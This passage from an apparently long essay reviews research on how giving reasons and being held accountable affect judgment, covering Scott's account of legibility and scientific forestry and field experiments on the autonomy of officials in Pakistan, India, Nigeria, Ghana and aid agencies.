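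Ericsson and Simon had predicted most of this. They argued that talking changes thinking only if it calls for extra information. A person mentally rotating a shape must find words for it, which slows her down but should not change the order of her thoughts. If she has to explain her choices, she must look for something new, such as why a move is good, and may then notice a rule or a mistake. In a 1962 experiment by Gagné and Smith, boys practised a puzzle that involves moving discs between pegs, and some had to say why they made each move. Those boys later solved a harder version in fewer moves than the others.

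The same account predicts the jam result. Students who analysed their preferences also had to attend to information they would otherwise have ignored, but that information was a poor basis for judging the jams. According to Ericsson and Simon's theory, asking people to explain themselves is likely to change their performance, and whether it helps depends on what new information they consider as a result.

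An average effect near zero can also result from gains on some tasks and losses on others. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) gave 24 students four kinds of problem and paid them for correct answers. Thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the students judged which of two gambles was worth more, such as a 32% chance of $6.90 or a 54% chance of $4.30 (the second is worth about 11 cents more on average). It lowered accuracy by 14 points when they added three three-digit numbers in their heads, and made no reliable difference on anagrams or visual pattern puzzles.

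Ericsson and Simon had allowed for a loss on tasks like the addition, because a student who is speaking can't keep rehearsing the totals she needs to remember. Their theory did not predict the gain on gambles. Each figure comes from only six people per condition, so the exact sizes of the effects are doubtful, though each person solved 45 problems. Russo and colleagues concluded that researchers should test whether talking alters a task instead of relying on theory to rule it out.

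Asking for explanations afterwards would avoid interfering with the work, but Russo and colleagues found that students who explained their work afterwards forgot or invented a good deal on all four tasks. An office that asks for reasons after a decision instead of before it may protect the decision but get a less faithful account.

### Intuitive tasks, analytic tasks and exceptions

McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, combined the two lines of research in one laboratory study. They gave people an intuitive task and an analytic task, and measured the quality of their judgments objectively in both. Reasoning explicitly made judgments worse on the intuitive task and better on the analytic one. The study helps answer Newell and Shanks's complaint about standards and makes it unlikely that the conflicting results come only from differences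 between laboratories.

The labels "intuitive" and "analytic" are of limited use to someone designing a procedure, because it is often hard to tell in advance which one fits a task. Other experiments identify more specific features, such as whether a problem brings to mind a quick but wrong answer. On these problems, asking for reasons can prompt people to reconsider. In one online experiment, people thought more reflectively when asked to justify their decisions, but not when made to wait.

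The effect of giving reasons also depends on whether they support or oppose the choice. In an experiment published in 1980, people had to write down reasons for and against both possible answers to a general-knowledge question before choosing one. Their confidence then matched their accuracy much better. In a follow-up in which people chose first, writing a reason for the chosen answer did not improve this match, but writing a reason against it did. Many official forms have space for the grounds of a decision but not for the best argument against it.

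Explaining can mislead people even when they are learning something that has rules. *The Hazards of Explanation* (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, 2013) reports two experiments, one on artefacts and one on people, in which participants learned to sort examples into categories. Some participants had to explain why each example belonged in its category, which made them look for a broad pattern. That is an advantage when the pattern covers every case. When the pattern had exceptions, the learners who explained did worse because they kept trying to extend the rule to cases it didn't fit.

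The danger for a decision-maker here differs from the one in the poster study, where participants gave weight to points that hadn't mattered to them before. Williams and colleagues' learners might have picked a feature that did matter and then relied on it too much. A new benefits clerk who explains each past ruling by a single principle might learn the ordinary cases quickly but get the exceptions wrong, though his explanations would sound better than those of a colleague who had memorized the rulings.

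### Answering to someone else

The women in the poster study did not expect anyone to read their reasons, but decision-makers in most institutions know they may have to justify themselves to a superior, a court or the public. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the experiments on this kind of accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999).

They concluded that accountability improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People are most likely to think hard and criticize their own ideas when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy, take an interest in how people reach their decisions, know something about the subject, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

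Each condition rules out an easier way to satisfy the audience. If people know what a superior thinks, they can simply agree with him. If they have already committed themselves to a choice, they can look for arguments that support it, which may make them more rigid. If they think the audience has no right to ask, they may resent the question or ignore it. A manager who announces her own view and then asks her staff to justify theirs therefore loses much of the benefit.

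Thinking harder does not always help, either. Lerner and Tetlock describe experiments in which people predicted outcomes, such as a student's grades, from one useful fact mixed with irrelevant ones. People tend to give the useful fact less weight when irrelevant facts accompany it. Those who expected to justify their predictions gave it even less weight, perhaps because they felt obliged to use all the information they had.

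People also favor defensible options when choosing between products. A 1989 experiment found that people are drawn to an option between two extremes, and that this attraction tends to be stronger among those who expect to justify their choice to others. A middle option is easy to defend because nobody can accuse the buyer of ignoring price or quality. This is a clear laboratory example of people preferring what they can defend, though a compromise is not necessarily a bad choice.

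Requiring reasons has had better results in auditing, where the standard of a good judgment is clearer. *The effect of justification type on agreement with a decision aid* (2001) reports that requiring people to justify every judgment improved their performance when they worked without a decision aid (a tool that suggests an answer), but not when they had one. Perhaps the aid already provided the discipline that giving reasons would have added.

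### Process accountability and outcome accountability

The experiments in Lerner and Tetlock's review mostly favoured process accountability over outcome accountability. For example, people who have put money into a failing project often put in more to avoid admitting a mistake. Holding them accountable for how well they made the decision reduced this tendency, while holding them accountable for results could make it worse. Outcomes depend partly on luck, so people judged by results have good reason to be anxious and defensive, and no particular reason to consider the arguments against their choice.

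*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), a later and much larger study, complicates this advice. Researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a forecasting tournament to process accountability, outcome accountability, a mixture of the two, or neither. Over ten months, forecasters with some kind of accountability were more accurate than those with none. But those accountable for their results did better than those accountable for their methods, and the gap grew with time.

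One likely explanation is that forecasters repeatedly found out whether they had been right. Those accountable for outcomes could therefore drop a method that failed, even if they could not say what was wrong with it, while those accountable for process had to keep to what counted as good thinking. Many of the earlier laboratory tasks lasted less than an hour and gave people little chance to learn from their results.

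Process accountability led forecasters to share what they knew more effectively, and others who saw their explanations became more accurate. Combining process and outcome accountability produced better forecasts than process accountability alone and better sharing than outcome accountability alone. Requiring people to give reasons could therefore make them less accurate than judging them by results would, but still be worthwhile because it helps those who read the reasons.

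Two other experiments, also published in 2017, tested whether process accountability changes how people think. In one, people could judge new cases well by remembering similar ones, and the researchers expected that having to justify their judgments would push them towards rules and make them less accurate. In the other, people had to weigh separate pieces of information, and the researchers expected justification to make them more accurate. In both, having to justify some judgments changed neither participants' strategies nor their accuracy, though they felt less confident in the judgments they justified. Giving reasons may therefore help and harm less than the best-known experiments suggest, at least when people have already learned the task and must justify only some of their judgments.

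### Features of a task that predict harm or help

The first question about a task is whether people can say what makes one option better than another. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues contrast a painting with a can opener. There are only a few plausible reasons to like a can opener, and they are probably the real ones, so stating them is unlikely to lead a buyer to a bad choice. It is harder to say why a painting appeals, or why a teacher seems effective in a ten-second clip.

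Giving reasons should do less harm to people who know the subject well, because they are less likely to think of points that conflict with their own opinions. In the poster study, women who had taken few art courses rated the paintings 7.4 on average if they gave no reasons and 5.6 if they did. Women who had taken more courses rated them 6.3 without giving reasons and 6.5 with reasons. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, but an earlier experiment on political attitudes had found the same pattern. The pattern also fits the results for wine and mushrooms, where describing did little harm to people who had learned the right concepts. Novices may therefore lose more than experts by giving reasons, although supervisors usually have the best grounds for demanding reasons from novices.

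Memory load is the easiest of these problems to fix. Students who talked while adding numbers in their heads also had to remember the totals, and pencil and paper would probably have removed most of the difficulty. Exceptions to a rule are harder to deal with, since people may not know they exist until they have misapplied the rule. A supervisor who knows of some exceptions can show them to a learner alongside ordinary cases before asking for an explanation.

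Errors caused by giving reasons also have to be compared with the errors people make without giving them. *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* treats the choice as a trade-off between intuitive responses, which go wrong when they are biased, and deliberate ones, which go wrong more often as the analysis becomes more complex. For example, a loan officer who has worked only in a prosperous district will have hunches based on the wrong cases when he judges applicants from a poor one. He can compare income with repayments in a few lines, so he should write down his reasons before deciding. He doesn't need to write down reasons for choosing a picture for his office.

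## Making a society readable to administrators: the loss of local knowledge

To tax or help millions of people its officials will never meet, a central government has to describe them and their land in standard terms, and it may change how they live to fit the description. James C. Scott argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that such changes can destroy practical knowledge on which people depended, and that this loss helped to explain some of the worst failures of government planning in the twentieth century. Requiring a loan officer to write down his reasons is different, because he still knows everything he knew before.

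### Scott's argument

Early modern European states knew little about their subjects' wealth, land or harvests, so they taxed crudely. Scott cites research finding that in seventeenth-century France, no community paid more than a third of its assessment under the main land tax. The Crown made up the shortfall by forcing loans, selling offices and quartering soldiers in towns. Quartering soldiers often ruined the towns.

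A central office can act only on what it can record, so its officials simplify society to make it administratively legible. They give people permanent surnames, replace local measures with standard ones and draw maps that assign each plot to a taxable owner.

Local arrangements were already legible to the people who lived with them. In a later essay, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), Scott points out that customary names identify people and places precisely enough for neighbours, while official names have to guide a stranger who works in many localities. Administrative legibility therefore makes a place readable to officials who know much less about it than its residents do.

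A simplified record changes things outside the office only when officials use their power to make the world match it. For example, a land register may list only individual owners and leave out a village's shared grazing rights. Once the courts enforce the register, the villagers lose those rights.

People can then lose the use of what Scott calls metis, practical knowledge acquired by experience in one place and hard to write down as rules. For example, captains hand over their ships to a harbour pilot because he knows the tides, sandbars and traffic of one port, though much of this knowledge would be useless in another. Mende farmers in one part of Sierra Leone also relied on metis when they grew a rice with long bristles, against textbook advice, because the bristles discouraged birds from eating the crop. An adviser who compared varieties only by their yield on a protected plot would have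 thought it a poor choice.

Metis overlaps with tacit knowledge, but the rice example shows that the two differ. The farmers could explain why they grew the rice, yet their knowledge was still at risk because the official advice took no account of birds.

Scott does not claim that legibility alone ruins societies. He gives four conditions and says that a full-scale disaster needs all of them:

- Officials have made the society legible enough to reorganize it.
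- Planners believe in high modernism, Scott's term for an uncritical confidence that science allows them to redesign society rationally.
- An authoritarian state is willing to force the design on people.
- Civil society is too weak to resist, often after a war, a revolution or an economic collapse.

*High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) quotes another passage from the book, where he lists only three conditions and treats the planners' ambition as part of the drive to put society in order. On either list, a government that keeps good records but has to negotiate with its citizens should avoid the worst outcomes.

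### German scientific forestry

Scott uses forestry as a model for the whole process. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony feared a shortage of wood and wanted to know how much they could cut each year without running down the supply. The forester Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants walking side by side through a surveyed plot with nails in five colours, one for each of five sizes of tree. They marked each tree with the matching nail. They then counted the trees of each size by subtracting the nails left in that colour from the number they had started with.

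Mathematicians drew up tables of how much saleable wood a standard tree of each size contained, and foresters used them to estimate the timber and revenue of a whole forest. The tables left out nearly everything else that people took from the trees, including fodder, thatch, fruit, medicines and resin.

The foresters then began to plant forests that were easier to count. They cleared the undergrowth, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted large areas at the same time in straight rows. They usually chose Norway spruce, which is hardy, grows fast and yields valuable wood. The old forests had been about three-quarters broadleaf, but the new ones were mostly conifers.

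The first crop, which could take 80 years to mature, reversed the decline in the domestic wood supply and earned more from the land. Crews with little training could manage it by following a few written rules. Peasants lost grazing, food and medicines, but these losses did not count against the forest's revenue.

The problems appeared with the second crop. Scott quotes an estimate that pure spruce stands dropped one or two grades in site quality over two or three generations, a production loss of 20 to 30%. He explains that the first crop had benefited from soil built up by the old forest. Clearing away the undergrowth and dead wood reduced the insects, birds and mammals that helped renew the soil, and trees of a single species and age were more vulnerable to pests and storms. Foresters later put up nest boxes for birds and brought in ant colonies, which local schoolchildren tended.

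The 20 to 30% fall compares later spruce crops with the first spruce crop, so it doesn't measure the loss from making the forest legible. That would require comparing the spruce with the mixed forest that would otherwise have stood there, and Scott gives no yield for that forest. If the first spruce crop had produced 50% more wood than the mixed forest, for example, a 25% fall would still have left the second crop 12.5% ahead of the mixed forest.

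### What foresters have measured since

The decline itself is less certain than Scott's account suggests. Evans, in *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry*, traces the alarm to reports from the 1920s of sickly second and third crops of spruce in Saxony. Much of the problem, he writes, arose because foresters had planted spruce on sites that did not suit it. A later review published by the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, adds that subsequent investigations did not confirm an extensive decline in Germany. It also gives results for other plantations:

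| Plantation | Change in growth from one crop to the next | Explanation or later result |
|---|---|---|
| Radiata pine, South Australia | Second crop about 30% lower | Better care of soil and weeds, with improved trees, made later crops outgrow the first |
| Patula pine, Swaziland, main soils | Third crop 11% above the second, just short of statistical significance | First and second crops had differed little |
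| Patula pine, Swaziland, phosphate-poor soils | Third crop about the same as the second | Growth had fallen between the first and second crops |
| Chinese fir, subtropical China | Second crop about 10% lower, third up to a further 40% lower | Researchers mainly blame burning, erosion and loss of nutrients |

The Swaziland results are the most reliable because researchers measured successive crops on exactly the same plots. They show that foresters can grow a single species intensively for three crops without a general fall in yield. The losses in Australia and China were large, but seem to have come more from how people treated the ground between crops than from planting one species. The two reviews are not independent, since both rely heavily on Evans's own research in Swaziland.

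Comparing crops over time can also hide damage to the soil, because other conditions change. European forests now generally grow faster than they did 50 years ago. On one group of plots in south-western Sweden, the second generation of spruce produced about 40% more wood in its first 40 years than the first generation had. Foresters credit nitrogen from polluted rain, more carbon dioxide in the air and better seedlings, any of which could mask a loss of fertility. They also credit the end of litter raking. Villagers had traditionally raked up fallen leaves and needles from the forest floor to use as animal bedding, so at least one local practice had been bad for the trees.

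A more informative comparison is between mixed and single-species stands growing at the same time on similar sites. Pretzsch and Schütze (2021), in *Tree species mixing can increase stand productivity, density and growth efficiency*, did this on 63 long-term plots in Germany, mapping each tree and its neighbours. Mixed stands grew 7 to 53% more than single-species stands, which means the single-species stands grew about 7 to 35% less. The advantage of mixing lasted for the whole rotation, from planting to harvest.

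That range includes Scott's 20 to 30%, but it measures something else. Pretzsch and Schütze think mixed species fit more growth into the same space, use resources more efficiently, or both. Their result does not show that spruce exhausts the soil over several generations.

Mixing species doesn't always help, either. In older long-term plots, pure spruce produced far more than mixtures on many sites. *Stand Structure and Type Drive Productivity in Chinese Fir Forests* reports that pure stands outgrew mixed ones, although it cites an average advantage of 15% for mixed forests across five continents. In Sweden, *Replacing monocultures with mixed-species stands* found the evidence on spruce mixtures too inconsistent for firm conclusions. It warns that a plot with more species is more likely to contain a very productive one, which can make diversity look more useful than it is.

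German foresters probably did overlook a way to grow more wood on some sites. But most of Pretzsch and Schütze's mixed stands were also planted and even-aged. They discovered the advantage of mixing species by measuring trees in far more detail than Beckmann had, so in this case the remedy was a more complete record.

### Collective farms and planned villages

Scott's cases involving people did much more harm than the forestry. Stalin's government caused a famine by forcing Soviet peasants off their holdings and onto collective farms, where officials could plan production and collect grain. The system survived partly because people worked around it. Tiny private plots, together with time, equipment and goods taken from the state sector, came to supply most of the dairy, fruit, vegetables and meat in the Russian diet.

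In Tanzania in the 1970s, Julius Nyerere's government forcibly moved scattered farmers into planned villages to farm collectively. Many resisted collective farming and drifted back to places better suited to grazing and crops. Scott takes both cases as evidence that formal plans depend on informal practices that planners ignore or prohibit.

### Working to rule

A work-to-rule strike is close to an experiment on whether written rules are enough to run a workplace. Employees keep working, but they follow every regulation to the letter and do only what their job descriptions require. The workers, machines and rules stay the same, and the only thing removed is what people normally do beyond the rules or against them.

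Scott reports that output slows to a crawl when workers follow only the written rules, which implies that the rules are not sufficient. During a long dispute at Caterpillar, which makes heavy machinery, workers went back to the inefficient procedures the engineers had specified and dropped the quicker ones they had worked out on the job.

He gives no figures for the lost output, and the test isn't fair. Strikers want the work to slow down, so they can choose the slowest reading of an ambiguous rule. Companies also write many rules to prevent accidents or settle who is to blame, and don't intend them as complete instructions.

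Even so, these strikes are good evidence that rules describe only part of a job. The same factory had worked faster with the same rulebook when workers were free to depart from it, so the strikes do not show that writing the rules down did any harm. Harm is more likely when managers enforce the rulebook as if it were complete, or replace the workers who know what it leaves out.

### Hayek on dispersed knowledge

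The economist Friedrich Hayek made a related argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much of the knowledge an economy needs concerns particular times and places, such as which ship is sailing half empty or which machine is standing idle. It is scattered among many people and keeps changing, so a central planner cannot gather it in time to use it.

Hayek's solution was to let people act on what they know and to coordinate them through prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, though few of them know the cause. People don't have to explain their decisions, so a merchant who fills half-empty ships can make a profit without telling an official how he finds them.

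DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, placed Scott's book at the end of the long campaign against central planning by Hayek and other economists of the Austrian school. Scott had already rejected the free-market conclusion, writing that large companies and markets also impose uniformity, because a price reduces differences of quality to a single number. The German foresters, for example, were growing what timber merchants wanted to buy.

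The political theorist Jacob Levy (2010) also contrasted Hayek's planner, who fails because he cannot know enough, with Scott's planners, who reshape society until it is easier to know and often learn much of what they need to administer it. The two theories therefore predict different failures. Hayek's planner orders the wrong amount of timber because he lacks information, while Scott's forester has an accurate count of a forest he has impoverished.

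### Selection, coercion and the benefits of being counted

Scott set out to explain disasters, so he chose schemes that had failed. These cases are evidence of how planning can go wrong, but not of how often it does. A fair count would also include the land registers, censuses and street plans that worked well and so attracted little attention.

His worst cases also combined legibility with violence. A government that seized peasants' grain and punished those who resisted could have caused a famine even if it had left their farming methods alone. We cannot tell from the history of collectivization how many of the deaths resulted from lost knowledge rather than from the seizures.

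One of Scott's lesser-known cases better separates the effects of standardization from those of coercion. Farmers in the Andes may work 12 to 15 separate plots and match their potato varieties to the soil, slope and altitude of each. Plant breeders developed an ideal potato and then asked farmers to supply the fertilizer, water and timing it needed. Scott, drawing on research by Jan Douwe van der Ploeg, reports that the new potatoes usually failed within three or four years. They failed even though farmers were largely free to plant a few, mix them with their own varieties or give them up, and that freedom limited the damage.

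Ignorance in a central office also harms people. DeLong replied to Scott in Cato Unbound (2010) that a state cannot restrain bandits or powerful local families if it knows nothing about their society. A poor farmer whose neighbours all know which field is his may still need a central register if the richest of them takes it.

People in several parts of the world learned to protect themselves against smallpox by giving themselves a mild case, long before scientists could explain why this worked. Scott presents the procedure as a triumph of practical knowledge, but by his own figures it killed 1 to 3% of those who underwent it, while the vaccination that replaced it killed about one in a thousand. A government that wants to vaccinate everybody also needs to know where people live.

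Scott accepts much of this. He says administrative simplifications are vital to welfare and freedom and make poor relief possible, and that high-modernist plans can encourage reform where planners have to negotiate with citizens. He also concedes that local knowledge is often linked to domination and exclusion, and that farmers who experiment without proper controls are likely to draw false conclusions. He objects to planners who leave no role for local knowledge.

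Political scientists have since tried to measure what states gain from legibility. Lee and Zhang (2017) argued that a government that knows more about its citizens can better prevent free-riding, such as using public services while avoiding tax. They measured legibility by the accuracy of ages in national censuses. Where records are poor, implausibly many people are listed as exactly 30 or 40. The measure has only 345 data points between 1960 and 2015, and it may partly reflect schooling, since people with little education are less likely to know their exact age.

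*No taxation without informational foundation* combines statistics from many countries with the histories of Argentina and Chile, and concludes that accurate information helps states raise revenue. But a rich and powerful state can also afford better records, so it is hard to tell which came first.

*Fiscal legibility and state development* (2024) examines this problem in colonial Mexico, where a new way of refining silver suddenly made production easier to observe. The process needed mercury, which the Spanish Crown controlled, so officials could estimate how much silver a district produced. The paper reports that mining districts then moved towards direct royal rule more than other districts did, and that the Crown invested more in gathering information there.

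Better records don't always have such effects. *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026) argues from the land register of Napoleonic France that, when politics is unstable, better records may affect revenue only locally. In *Measuring State Self-Legibility in the Digital Age*, Phillips compared different government records of the same schools and asked what changes when a school or clinic becomes legible, and his preliminary answer was "not much".

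These results are compatible with Scott's argument, because he also says that legibility makes states more powerful. Tax revenue and direct rule measure what the state gained, and both may have left the people of a Mexican mining district worse off. To test his claim about lost knowledge, researchers would have to compare how well farms or schools perform under more and less standardized administration while keeping the level of coercion the same. Experiments that vary officials' autonomy come closer to this test.

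### From plans to people

People who give reasons leave things out, as the foresters' tables did. These omissions don't harm their decisions as long as they keep making them as before. The harm to the forest began when foresters replanted it to match the tables. People do something similar when they start deciding only by what they can write down, as some of the women choosing posters seem to have done. Nobody coerced those women, so people can lose the benefit of what they know even when none of Scott's political conditions are present.

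An employer can cause the loss by treating a written account as complete. If the Scottish manufacturer had dismissed his dyer after getting him to convert the handfuls into weights, he would have kept the recipe but lost the man who knew when to depart from it. A national plan can do more damage than a poor rule that spoils some cloth in one workshop, because it can repeat the same mistake in every village at once.

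Trying to uncover what an expert knows can also be worth the trouble. Scott retells a secondhand story from medical training about a doctor who was remarkably good at diagnosing early syphilis but could not say how he did it. Hospital administrators asked two colleagues to watch him examine patients. After several weeks, they and the doctor realized that he had been noticing a slight tremor in patients' eyes, which other doctors could then learn to look for.

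If the story is true, the hospital handled him well. Laboratory tests had already confirmed his diagnoses, so the hospital could trust them before anyone understood how he made them. It then learned how by watching him work. Requiring him to explain every diagnosis might have stopped him from making his best ones. Scott notes that tests could verify nearly all the expert intuitions he describes, which makes them safer to rely on than hunches nobody can check.

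The forest example also suggests that the harm from requiring reasons could take a long time to appear. An office that introduces detailed forms may lose nothing at first, because its experienced staff still know what the forms leave out. Any loss would come later, when people trained only on the forms replace those staff. Scott does not measure this delayed loss in offices, and an hour-long laboratory study of justification could not detect it.

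## Documentation, review and discretion in public offices

Public officials usually have to record what they decide and why. A purchasing officer files the quotations he received, an inspector notes why he visited a factory, and an agency that changes a safety rule publishes its grounds. Auditors, courts and legislators use these records to catch fraud, favouritism and carelessness.

Requiring written reasons delays decisions, because officials need time to write them and get them approved. Officials who expect criticism may also choose whatever is easiest to defend, as people sometimes do in laboratory experiments on accountability. And rules may prevent officials from using what they know. An inspector who smells solvent outside a factory can't act on it if he must visit factories in alphabetical order. The farmers Scott describes had the same problem with official advice that didn't account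 for birds.

Economists and political scientists have measured the effects of giving officials more or less freedom. Most of this research concerns monitoring and autonomy in general, so it gives only indirect evidence about the duty to give reasons.

### Purchasing officers in Punjab

The study closest to a test of paperwork requirements is a field experiment in Pakistan, reported in *The allocation of authority in organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021). The researchers worked with the government of Punjab and 600 officers who bought everyday supplies, such as paper and pens, for public offices. Government auditors normally released payment only once an officer had satisfied them, and they could keep asking for more documents.

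The researchers gave some randomly chosen officers more autonomy through a fixed list of the documents auditors could demand and more cash for small purchases that needed no prior approval. A second group could earn bonuses for buying at good prices, a third got both autonomy and bonuses, and a control group got neither. Autonomy alone reduced the prices officers paid by about 9%, with no loss of quality.

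Autonomy saved the most money where auditors left many approvals until the end of the financial year. Where auditors approved purchases promptly, bonuses lowered prices but autonomy did not. The harm therefore seems to have come more from slow approval than from the checking itself, and a deadline for auditors might have achieved some of the same savings. Officers received the shorter list of documents and the extra cash together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

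Auditors check purchases in advance because officers might otherwise take bribes or favour their friends. In Punjab, prices did not rise when these checks became weaker, which suggests that corruption was not the main problem there. But the prices of pens and paper are easy to compare, and officers in every group had their purchases recorded by the researchers. The result may not apply to projects such as bridges, where an officer has far more room to hide a bribe.

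*Autonomy*, an article on the development economics website VoxDev about the experiment, suggests giving officers more autonomy and rigorously auditing their purchases afterward. An audit at that stage can't delay a delivery, but it can still make officers cautious, because they know when they buy that someone will look at the file.

### Pollution inspectors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested a different restriction on officials. Environmental inspectors in the Indian state of Gujarat normally decided which industrial plants to visit. Working with the regulator, the researchers doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants but required the regulator to assign the extra visits by lottery.

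Doubling the inspections only slightly increased compliance. Inspectors found fewer extreme violators on random visits than on visits they chose themselves, which suggests that they had some idea of where to look. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 100 plants are extreme polluters and the regulator can make only 10 visits. Choosing plants at random would find one extreme polluter on average, while an inspector whose guesses are right half the time would find five.

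The treated plants received more visits, and the extra visits were random. To separate the effects of these changes, Duflo and colleagues built a model in which the regulator receives a rough signal of each plant's pollution and assigns inspections to reduce pollution as much as possible. In this model, half of the plants get less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expects to be dirtiest may get ten. Inspections assigned by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This ratio is simulated, so it depends on the model as well as the experiment.

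A lottery restricts inspectors much more than a duty to give reasons does. An inspector who had to write "strong smell of solvent, complaints from neighbours" before each visit could still have gone to the right plant. The loss under the lottery therefore shows how much an office could lose if a rule prevented inspectors from using what they know. A duty to explain would do as much harm only if inspectors could put none of their suspicions into words, or if their superiors rejected the reasons they gave.

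Discretion also left many plants with almost no visits, and Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator had poor information about pollution. The inspectors' guesses were much better than chance, but the study concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

The regulator also got information from private auditors' reports, where tighter control clearly helped. *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?*, a summary from the International Growth Centre, a research organization, describes a separate experiment in Gujarat. Plants ordinarily hired and paid their own auditors and could dismiss them after a year. Those auditors falsified readings to make many plants appear just within the legal limits.

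Under the reformed system, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. The new auditors' reports were statistically indistinguishable from the truth, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. Random assignment helped here because polluters had previously chosen their own auditors and used that choice to find lenient ones. Random assignment of inspections, however, replaced choices based on knowledge of the plants.

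### Civil servants in Nigeria and Ghana

Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, examined how whole government organizations in the Nigerian civil service perform under different kinds of management, which experiments on a single task cannot show. They collected independent engineers' assessments of progress on 4,700 public projects and surveyed management in the organizations responsible for them.

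According to a World Bank account of the research, project completion was 14% higher in organizations where officials had one standard deviation more autonomy, and 12% lower where performance-based management, meaning incentives and monitoring, was one standard deviation greater. The figures vary between versions of the study. Overall, 38% of the projects had never started and only 31% were complete.

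These results are correlations. Rasul and Rogger observed existing management practices, and a ministry might monitor its staff closely because its projects are already failing. The two kinds of management also tend to occur together (their correlation is about 0.4 to 0.5), which makes their effects harder to separate.

The survey's measure of monitoring covers whether an organization collects indicators of progress, how managers review them, and whether they reward officials for results. Collecting and reviewing indicators resembles documentation, but rewarding officials does not, so the study provides little evidence about what would happen if a ministry stopped asking for written reasons and changed nothing else.

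*Management and bureaucratic effectiveness* (Rasul, Rogger and Williams, 2017) repeated the research in Ghana, with a survey of nearly 3,000 civil servants and records of 3,628 projects. In a later article on Ghana, *Management, Organizational Performance, and Task Clarity* (2021), they again found that projects went better with autonomy and worse with incentives and monitoring. The negative association with monitoring was weaker when officials could define the task clearly in advance. For example, a supervisor can usefully count new wells, but would learn little by counting the meetings held to draft a policy.

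### Aid projects and their reports

Foreign aid agencies manage projects thousands of miles away for legislators who want evidence that the money did some good. Honig (2018), in *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, argues that agencies under political pressure control their field staff more tightly to produce figures they can report. The staff then have less freedom to respond when conditions change, and less reason to learn about those changes because they could not act on them. One employee of USAID, the American aid agency, told him that few of her colleagues learned much about the world beyond the embassy walls.

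Honig assembled ratings of more than 9,000 projects in 140 countries, carried out by nine agencies between 1994 and 2013. He compared how each agency's ratings changed between stable countries and fragile ones, where events are harder to predict. Every agency's ratings were lower in fragile countries, but the drop was much smaller for agencies with more autonomy.

The model predicts that, on a six-point scale, the least autonomous agency's projects would score over half a point lower in a country as fragile as Nigeria than in one as stable as Armenia. For the most autonomous agency, the difference would be about 0.06 of a point.

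This is also a correlation, across only nine agencies. Each agency has its own standards for a rating of four or five, so Honig could not tell whether one agency's projects were better than another's, but his comparison within agencies avoids that problem. Agencies often rated their own work, but the pattern remained when he controlled for who did the evaluation. He also found no sign that the more autonomous agencies chose easier places to work.

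His measure of autonomy is a greater weakness for the present question. He used surveys of how predictable an agency's funding was, whether recipients had to buy from the donor's own country, and whether the agency worked through the recipient government's accounts and purchasing systems. None of these measures how many reasons field staff had to write. His scores agreed fairly well with a separate survey of aid experts, which makes them more credible as a measure of autonomy, though not of documentation.

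Honig's interviews in South Africa relate more directly to documentation. In the mid-2000s, USAID and DFID, then the British aid department, were both trying to improve how South African municipalities handled money and delivered services. On Honig's autonomy scale from 0 to 1, DFID scored 0.80 and USAID 0.36.

USAID began by sending trainers to hold sessions in conference rooms and record how many people attended, which one participant called counting "bums on seats". Members of the team realized the training wasn't working, but they still had attendance targets to meet. Another contractor described a general pressure from USAID to "document more than do". By contrast, DFID placed advisers in municipalities for two or three years, let them set many of their own goals, and accepted reports that relied on their judgment.

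Honig judges the DFID project more successful, though not an overwhelming success. But the two projects differed in more than their reporting, and an adviser who lives in a town for two years might achieve more than a visiting trainer under any reporting system. Honig would answer that reporting helped determine the design, because USAID needed results it could count and attendance is easy to count. On that account, USAID kept accurate figures and proper paperwork but chose the wrong kind of project.

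Honig expects tight control to work better than autonomy in predictable places and on tasks where a standard procedure gives good results, such as baking a cake from a recipe. Given discretion, field staff may misjudge a situation, act in their own interest or treat people unequally, and he mentions police discretion as a source of racial disparities. IGC's *Choices, choices*, a commentary on his related book, adds that the case for autonomy depends on staff being motivated, so an agency that loosens its controls also has to hire well.

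### Hard look review

US federal agencies must by law give reasons for their decisions, and a court can cancel a decision if the reasons are inadequate. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires courts to set aside agency actions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". From about 1970, judges increasingly read this to mean that an agency must take a "hard look" at the problem and show in writing that it did.

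The Supreme Court gave the standard its best-known form in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The federal agency for road safety had ordered carmakers to install airbags or automatic seat belts, but withdrew the order in 1981. It explained that carmakers planned to fit nearly all cars with automatic belts that drivers could detach, and that many drivers would probably leave them detached.

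The Court found this explanation inadequate. If detachable belts were the problem, the agency could have required airbags, and it had not discussed that option. Under *State Farm*, an agency has to examine the relevant data and connect the facts it finds to the choice it makes. It acts unlawfully if it:

- relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- ignores an important aspect of the problem;
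- gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence; or
- reaches a conclusion too implausible to reflect a difference of opinion or its own expertise.

Judges review the reasons an agency gave when it acted, so its lawyers can't repair a weak explanation by offering a better one in court. Officials therefore have to prepare their defence before they announce a decision. A sound rule with a bad explanation can fail, so Mansfield's governor would have done badly under this system.

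The requirement had a good result in the airbag case. After the ruling, the government issued a new order for automatic protection in 1984, which it would have dropped if enough states had made people wear seat belts. Congress later required airbags. The road safety agency estimates that frontal airbags saved more than 50,000 lives in the United States by 2017. The ruling stopped the agency from dropping automatic protection without giving reasons, though it was not responsible for all of the lives saved.

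### Has review slowed rule-making?

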